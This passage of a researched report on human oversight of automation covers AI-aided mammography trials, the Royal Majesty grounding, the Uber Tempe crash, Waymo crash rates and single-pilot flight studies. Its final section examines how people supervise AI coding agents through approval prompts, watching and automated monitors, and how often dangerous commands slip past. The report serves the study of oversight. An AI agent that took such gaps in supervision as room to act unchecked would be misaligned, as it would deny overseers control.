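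Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, divided the trial's readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases without the tool. With the tool, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct decisions in total. The six strongest readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, or about 13 fewer correct decisions. The tool had marked 82 per cent of the easier cancers but only 27 per cent of the harder ones, so it failed mostly on cases where readers needed help, a risk that follows from the failure equations.

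The finding about the strongest readers is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory, and chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. The six strongest readers recalled 40 per cent of the harder cancers without the tool and about 26 per cent with it, while the other 44 recalled 29 per cent without it. Because the six were identified by their results without the tool, some had probably been lucky, and part of the fall may have occurred because that luck did not repeat. Povyakalo and colleagues thought luck had little influence because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they found.

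### AI in place of a second reader

Newer systems use neural networks trained on large collections of past mammograms, and they rate the whole examination as well as marking features. One of these, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score, with 1 to 7 meaning low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk.

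MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the scores followed the usual scale, about nine in ten women in the AI group had one human reading instead of two. The single radiologist was not blind to the AI, which also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University. Women in the comparison group had the standard two readings without AI.

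*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The true rate with AI could therefore be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher than with standard reading. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so AI met this criterion, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

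Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers found by the end of the interval, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading. Both approaches correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. In an earlier analysis, described in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The higher detection rate is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because interval cancers fell by much less than detection rose. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If most of the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the cancers that would not have appeared by then would probably have been found at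 the next screening, and finding them sooner still gives the women earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to treatment they did not need.

In the trial, one radiologist with AI did at least roughly as well as two radiologists. Seeing the AI's marks may have caused some automation bias, but not enough to make the combination clearly worse than double reading. The trial can't show how much the radiologist added to the AI, because no group used AI alone.

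A different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists blind to the AI's results. Two radiologists read every examination, and a high AI score could send it for discussion even if neither had found it suspicious. One radiologist with the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than the two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

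### An alarm that waits for the reader

Eisemann and colleagues report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. At least one of them used the AI for 260,739 women, and for more than half of those women, only one did.

The AI gave radiologists two kinds of help. It tagged examinations that it rated very unlikely to show cancer as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent of examinations. The radiologist first read these without help, and only if they judged an examination unsuspicious did the AI raise an alarm, show the suspicious area and prompt them to reconsider.

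After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and in some women never spread. Radiologists found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

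The safety net raised 2,233 alarms. Radiologists rejected 1,156 and accepted 1,077, and the accepted alarms led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may slightly overstate the benefit, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Still, the alarm clearly helped find many cancers in cases that at least one radiologist had judged normal. Because it sounds only after the reader has decided, it is also a practical way to have people judge first, and they have to reconsider only when the system disagrees.

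The "normal" tag may have done some harm. Among examinations with this tag, readers in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 (about 13 per 100,000), while those in the comparison group found 25 in 107,164 (about 23 per 100,000). If the tag caused the whole difference, it led readers to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the safety net found.

There are reasons to doubt that it did. The difference is of borderline statistical significance. Readers in both groups sent about 5 per cent of these examinations for discussion, so those in the AI group had evidently not stopped looking. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, and may have left it off for images that looked odd despite the tag.

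### What an observational study can show

The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists could choose which software to use for each examination. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as the AI software's lack of a zoom tool at first. As a result, the comparison group had a disproportionate number of women with cancer, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

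The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. They also tested the method on a made-up intervention that could have no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8 per cent. Such a correction can account only for the reasons for choosing AI that the researchers recorded, so it would miss, for example, a radiologist who glanced at an image before deciding which software to use. Random assignment, as in MASAI, accounts for both recorded and unrecorded reasons.

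PRAIM was observational, but it counted how often the alarm sounded, how often radiologists changed their minds and how many cancers were then found, and these counts do not depend on the comparison group. It also included 119 radiologists and equipment from five manufacturers, so it reflects ordinary practice better than a small trial could. But it has not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, so nobody knows how many cancers both the readers and the AI missed, or how many of the 1,156 rejected alarms were correct.

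*A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) describes a planned American trial comparing readers with and without AI. Like MASAI, the trial has no group in which AI reads alone, so it cannot show whether the reader is needed.

### AI that clears images without a reader

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI or PRAIM by testing a strategy in which AI declares low-risk examinations normal and no radiologist reads them. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, explains that Transpara scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, while two radiologists read examinations with scores of 8 to 10 with AI support. The strategy therefore removed both human readings for nearly two thirds of the women.

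The trial covered 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent. It detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading, but the share of women recalled also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays, detection and recall stayed about the same.

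Every examination in the trial also went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone and the researchers could see what the AI strategy had missed. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page from Transpara's manufacturer, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. For ten of those 11, only one of the two radiologists in standard reading had noticed the cancer, so a single human reader would probably have missed several of them too.

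In the trial, AI both cleared the low-risk examinations and helped radiologists with the rest. Clearing examinations can only reduce the number of cancers found, so the gain must have come from the help given to radiologists. A programme that used AI to clear examinations without helping radiologists with the rest is unlikely to find more cancers.

### When readers see the AI's verdict

These studies differ in how much human reading they removed and in whether the AI could influence the remaining readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes another study, GEMINI, in which two people read every examination and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the examination with the suspicious areas marked.

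| Study | Human readings removed | What readers saw of the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The second reading for most women | Marks on the images while reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD | None in practice; one in the comparison with AI and a single radiologist | Nothing while reading |
| PRAIM | None | The "normal" tag before reading; alarms only after their own verdict |
| Córdoba | Both readings for nearly two thirds of women | AI support while reading the rest |
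| GEMINI | None | Nothing until they had decided not to recall |

Cancer detection rose both in MASAI, where readers saw the AI's marks, and in ScreenTrustCAD, where they did not. But the studies used different software, readers and recall policies, so their results cannot show which approach is better. Hiding the AI's verdict also leaves more disagreements to settle, which required senior readers in GEMINI.

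A British trial called EDITH may provide better evidence. It began inviting women in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. In one group, AI replaces the second reader. After an expert has read the images, the AI looks for cancers the expert may have missed, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). In another group, the AI first rates each woman's risk, and the experts use this rating. One expert reads the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. A third group has standard double reading.

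Better results in the group where the expert reads first would support keeping the AI's verdict hidden. However, the comparison will not isolate the effect of reading order, because the groups also differ in how many experts read the high-risk examinations. A specialist will still look at every scan, so EDITH will not test AI on its own.

### Finding the errors that nobody reads for

A service that stopped reading low-risk examinations would lose the human check that revealed the AI's misses in Córdoba. Interval cancers would then be the most direct remaining evidence of misses, but they appear months or years later, by which time the AI may have cleared many more women with similar cancers.

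Having radiologists read a random sample of the examinations that the AI cleared would reveal very little about the cancers it misses. In PRAIM's comparison group, readers found a cancer in about one in 4,300 of the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. If a service cleared 100,000 women a year and radiologists read 5 per cent of those examinations, they would find about one cancer a year. If the AI's misses doubled, they would find about two, and that increase would be too small to distinguish from chance.

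A service can check more quickly whether the AI is behaving as it did during testing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers first tested the system on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The data had shifted enough between the two stages that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold for flagging an examination.

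Staff can look for such a shift by tracking the share of examinations that the AI flags, without knowing which women have cancer. If the share suddenly rises or falls, they should stop clearing examinations until someone finds the cause. Tracking this share would not reveal a rare type of cancer that the AI has always missed, so a service would still need to trace interval cancers back to the original images.

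The same study shows that AI can outperform a human reader at finding cancer without being nearly perfect. Over 39 months of follow-up, Google's system had detected 54 per cent of the cancers and the first human reader 44 per cent. When AI clears low-risk examinations, it looks nearly perfect partly because so few of the women have cancer, but it still has to choose the right examinations to clear. In PRAIM, the AI tagged 57 per cent of all examinations as normal, and these contained only 45 (1.6 per cent) of the 2,881 cancers that screening found.

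Good trial results do not by themselves authorize a system to work without a human reader. ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara's American clearance and European certificate cover it only as an aid to physicians, and that nobody should base decisions about patients solely on Transpara's output. Using it to clear examinations without a reader is still experimental.

### Dividing the cases

The table uses results from PRAIM's AI group to estimate what radiologists gain by reading the examinations that AI classifies as normal. It counts two readings of each examination and assumes that both took the average time recorded in the AI software.

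| | AI tag "normal" | No "normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Average time per reading | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Women recalled without a cancer diagnosis | 1,885 | 8,039 |
| Such recalls for each cancer found | 94 | 5 |
| Hours of reading for each cancer found | about 170 | about 2.4 |

Radiologists spent nearly half of their time reading examinations tagged "normal" and found about 1 per cent of the cancers in them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the comparison group, instead of 17.6 per cent, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower instead of 2.5 per cent. Whether to stop reading them depends on how a programme weighs missing 20 cancers against avoiding 1,885 unnecessary recalls and saving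 about 3,400 hours of work.

Radiologists could make much better use of the hours they spend reading examinations tagged "normal". The safety net's 2,233 alarms led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alarms. The typical examination with an alarm took 99 seconds to read, so at that pace a radiologist would need about 60 hours to read all of them. Having a second radiologist review the 1,156 rejected alarms would take about 32 hours more. Nobody yet knows how many cancers that review would find, but finding even one would make it a better use of time than reading examinations tagged "normal".

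Dividing the cases between an AI and a radiologist can also produce better results than either would achieve alone when the AI is worse than the radiologist overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a study on stored images in which the AI decided the cases it classified as normal with high confidence, and radiologists decided the rest with its help.

| | Cancers detected | Normal cases correctly cleared |
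|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Cases divided between them | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI's confidence showed which cases it could handle, as in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment, so radiologists did not have to judge its advice on every image. But the study used stored images, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave once the AI had removed most of the normal cases from their workload.

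Radiologists' work would change considerably if they read only the examinations that the AI had not tagged as normal. In PRAIM's AI group, 0.6 per cent of all examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6 per cent of those without a "normal" tag. Alberdi and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists judge images differently when disease is more common. In Córdoba, if all the recalls came from examinations that radiologists read, they recalled about 15 per cent of the women whose images they saw. Radiologists who saw only these examinations might become too ready to recall women, or get too little practice with normal images to take over if the AI failed. Eisemann and colleagues collected their data while radiologists were still learning to use the AI, and expect that its effects might change as radiologists become more familiar with it.

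For most women, the evidence favours dividing the cases rather than having two people and a machine check every one. The evidence for removing only the second human reading is stronger than the evidence for removing both, because MASAI tested it in a randomised trial and followed the women for interval cancers. A programme that removes both should start with the examinations that the AI scores lowest, and keep reading those of a similar group of women in the standard way until it can compare interval cancers between the two groups.

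## Accidents and operating records from transport

In the laboratory, people with an automated aid overlooked many problems that people without one noticed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has found professionals doing the same on a ship's bridge and in a test car. Its accident investigations show how such failures develop. Operating records are a better guide to how often they happen, and some of the most detailed records come from driverless cars.

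### A ship 17 miles off course

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. Its autopilot steered a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and ignores drift. The autopilot did not detect the change, and wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west. At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

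The receiver signaled the failure with a one-second chirp, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage, about 33 and a half hours. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a loud external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen the letters. They had apparently been reading the ship's coordinates from the same small screen every hour.

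The captain required these hourly readings so that officers would plot the ship's position on a paper chart. The plots could not serve as a check on the autopilot because they used the same receiver that was giving the autopilot wrong positions, so some 33 plots in a row repeated the error. A separate receiver, which used radio signals from land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The second officer regarded it as a backup for use only if the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was much further off course than that, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

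The officers relied instead on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed almost perfectly. The alarm had worked in earlier GPS failures, so the officers had good reason to trust it. Wiener and Curry had warned in 1980 that crews would come to treat a backup alarm as their main source of information. The NTSB saw the same pattern in an airliner crash at Romulus, Michigan, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking that the wing flaps were set for take-off.

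Near land, the officers also had evidence that did not depend on these instruments. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar where he expected the one at the entrance to Boston's shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights, or later, blue and white water ahead. A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

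The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers might have decided they no longer needed a second source of position. It recommended that ships' systems automatically compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ. The automatic comparison would be just as thorough after three years of matching positions as on the first day.

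### A test car and its operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

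| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
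| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force.

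The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. By then the operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

Uber's engineers had relied on the operator when they designed the system. Because they worried about false alarms, they made it wait one second before responding to an emergency, without giving any warning, so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could act. They also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving, partly to prevent interference between the two radars. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the accident and cut the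 impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Designers can therefore make the machine less safe too, if they leave out safeguards because they expect a person to be monitoring it.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. After the crash, it restored the second operator, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The braking is the most dependable of these changes because it does not need anyone's attention. Skitka's experiment with pairs suggests that a second operator will help less, although Uber gave its two operators different jobs, which should reduce loafing.

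### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

Suppose a machine fails 1,000 times, operators catch 990 of the failures, and the other ten cause accidents. Investigators will find that an operator missed the failure in all ten. If operators catch only 100 failures, investigators will find the same thing in all 900 accidents. The individual reports could read the same, although operators caught 99 per cent of failures in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

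To find the rescue rate, we would also need to count the failures that people caught, but a successful rescue usually leaves little record. Uber listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode over about 18 months. In one, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. If the operator had avoided the parked car too, the rescue would not have been on the list.

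Companies that test automated cars log "disengagements", when the system stops driving or the operator takes over. Uber's operators could mark one as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if the car was merely behaving oddly. But the car might have coped without the takeover, and engineers would have to simulate what it would have done next to find out. Some takeovers are also responses to a request from the system. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator took control within three seconds of such a request, which shows only that the operator could respond to an alert.

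A log of takeovers also leaves out the times when an operator was not watching and nothing went wrong. Uber's cameras could have shown these lapses, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Airline records similarly leave out mistakes that one pilot makes and another quietly corrects.

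### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Many ordinary cars can now steer and control their speed but, unlike driverless taxis, need a driver who watches constantly. Their owners have much the same job as Uber's operator, without the training. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on the automation contributed to crashes of such cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

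Waymo, which runs the taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
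| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The advantage has held as the cars have driven more miles. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94, 82 and 82 per cent for the same three types of crash after 220 million miles. In a 2025 journal article covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93 per cent.

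The human rates come from police crash records for passenger vehicles on similar streets, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for "any reported injury" because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury figures for underreporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

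The company did these calculations itself, but the crash counts come from reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. A bigger limitation is that the human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The cars are much safer than the average driver in these places, but the table cannot show how they compare with a sober, alert driver.

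Waymo's record also cannot show how the same cars would do with a supervisor at the wheel, but the break-even rule gives some idea. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Suppose a supervisor could have prevented all three, and took over once every 10,000 miles. That would mean about 27,000 takeovers, and if more than three of them caused a serious crash, the supervisor would have done more harm than good. A real supervisor would probably not have prevented all three, since there is sometimes little a car can do to avoid being hit.

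Driverless cars are hard to compare directly with supervised ones because people use driver assistance on different roads from those in Waymo's comparison, often freeways. A low crash rate for assisted driving could be due to the roads, the car or drivers intervening to prevent crashes.

Waymo still employs people who help its cars remotely. A car can request their advice when, for example, a closed road blocks its way, but it continues driving itself. Because the car initiates contact, remote staff do not have to notice a rare failure during hours of normal driving, but they also cannot be relied on to correct a mistake the car has not detected. The crash rates include any benefit from this help.

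### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed rest periods would last two hours or more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether the proposal could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Dutch and German aerospace researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, ran a large survey and tested crews in two simulators.

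In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025), five crews flew a simulated Airbus A320 in the early morning, with one pilot resting for part of the flight while the other flew alone. For three crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest period, so the lone pilot had to wake the other, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the fire 40 minutes after a full rest period. The interrupted crews dealt with the fire just as quickly, but one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act and left the work to his colleague. Pilots also reported more fatigue and boredom while flying alone than before or after.

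*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in an Airbus A350 simulator with a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. The "resting" pilots waited awake in another room, but after returning they had to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes to simulate grogginess. Most participants found this rule hard to follow. One pilot who was flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for the sick passenger, and the crew corrected the mistake after the other pilot returned. On an ordinary flight, such a correction might never have been recorded.

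Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the proposal is as safe as normal operation. They gave several reasons:

- **Incapacity.** In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Existing sensors are less accurate, and software that looks for strange control inputs is little use during a cruise that may require no inputs for hours.
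- **Cross-checking.** The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace a colleague who checks the pilot's decisions.
- **Waking up.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and it is unclear which decisions a pilot can safely make during that time.
- **Toilet breaks.** Pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, and the test procedure assumed 150 minutes alone at the controls.

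The study is weak evidence that flying alone is dangerous, because so few crews took part. But the standard was equivalent safety, and such a small test could not establish that either. The manufacturers also had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA decided it needed more research and new cockpit technology before it could recommend going ahead.

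Most of these objections concern the other pilot rather than the autopilot. A second pilot can notice that a colleague is ill or has chosen the wrong airport, however reliable the autopilot is. The case for two pilots is therefore stronger than the case for having someone watch a machine that already works alone. A better autopilot will not remove the need for a second pilot unless the aircraft can also fly without the remaining pilot.

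### What removing the monitor requires

A machine without a human monitor needs a safe state that it can reach alone. A driverless car can usually pull over or stop, but an airliner has to keep flying until a person or an automatic system lands it, perhaps hours later. The machine must also be able to detect that something is wrong. The Royal Majesty could have slowed down or stopped in open water, but its autopilot did not detect that the position it was using was false.

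Limiting where and when a machine operates makes its task easier. Waymo's record comes from city streets in places with little snow, and a driverless metro has an even simpler task because it runs on its own track. The proposal for airliners also sets limits, since one pilot would be alone only during cruise, with the autopilot on and no serious fault at the start. But if a fault or a storm arises later, the aircraft cannot pull over while the other pilot wakes up.

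The organisation also needs enough operating experience to support its claims about safety. If failures happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(no failures) = exp(−rate × n)

The chance of seeing no failures in n miles falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate per mile multiplied by n is about 3. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below some figure, an organisation therefore needs to record about three divided by that figure in miles without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

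| Claimed upper limit on the crash rate | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 3.77 per million miles (human drivers, any injury) | 0.8 million |
| 0.21 per million miles (human drivers, serious injury) | 14 million |
| 1 per 100 million miles (close to the US rate of road deaths) | 300 million |
| 1 per billion miles | 3 billion |

Supporting the same claim takes more miles if some failures occur. With three failures, the multiplier is about 7.8 instead of 3. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, which supports a claim that its serious-crash rate is below about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

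By the same rule, a person can learn little about a machine's failure rate from watching it succeed. After three and a half years without a silent failure, the Royal Majesty's officers could have concluded only that such failures happened less often than about once every 14 months. The Tempe operator, after 73 completed trips, could have ruled out only a failure rate above about one trip in 24.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but that record reflects the performance of the car and its operator together. To use supervised miles as evidence about the car alone, a company must count every time the operator had to intervene as a failure of the car. It must also check whether its earlier miles still apply after it changes the software or moves to a new city.

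A company can't collect unsupervised miles until it removes the supervisor, so it has to base the first decision to do so on other evidence. Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by tests, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. It then checks that argument against the crash record. Waiting for the crash record alone would put people at risk if the argument were wrong. Over the 14 million miles needed to show that a car has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a car no better than human drivers would have about three serious crashes.

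## People supervising AI agents, and laws that require a human

An AI agent carries out a task in many small steps. When a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it may read files, edit code, run commands and upload the result. Most of these steps are harmless, but a wrong one can delete data or publish a secret. The agent's supervisor, much like Uber's operator in Tempe, has to catch a rare bad decision by an automated system.

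### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it. The agent shows the command it is about to run and waits for an answer. Nothing runs without approval, but the work stops until the person answers, and the quickest way to restart it is to click "approve".

A person can also let the agent run, watch it and interrupt when something looks wrong. If the person stops paying attention, every action goes through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that agents produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than people can review them. Experienced developers cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Watching is also little use when an action takes a second and can't be reversed. Some agents work while nobody is watching. Nuro, a customer of the AI company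 Anthropic, runs research agents overnight and gets finished code to review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An automated monitor can screen every action and send a few to a person for review. Some monitors block a suspicious action before it happens, while others search the records afterwards. Most of what the person reviews is usually false alarms, and nobody sees the harmful actions the monitor misses.

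### What people do with approval prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, which is stronger evidence because it suggests they object when they have a reason to read. The comparison is still inexact, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

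Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they get. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

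The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own code and may have been more careless. That doesn't explain the decline, since the stakes stayed the same throughout a session. Some of the decline could come from hasty testers, who would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, but the decline also fits the older findings on vigilance.

Careless approvals may also affect later models, because developers can train them on people's responses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that poor oversight could then reinforce itself.

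### Reviewing the finished code

People can review the code after the agent finishes, instead of approving each command. At software companies, a colleague already reads each proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The data cover 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written.

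The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated reviewers.

| Share of proposed changes with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
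| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People did at least as much reviewing in total as before. If the shares in the table start from the same period as the growth figures, people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, and the number with no human comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving twice as many without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

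The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that the human reviews the company gave up had not prevented many obvious failures, or that the automated reviewers caught those failures instead. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects, and also miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain. A security flaw that nobody has discovered yet would not appear in their data.

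### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

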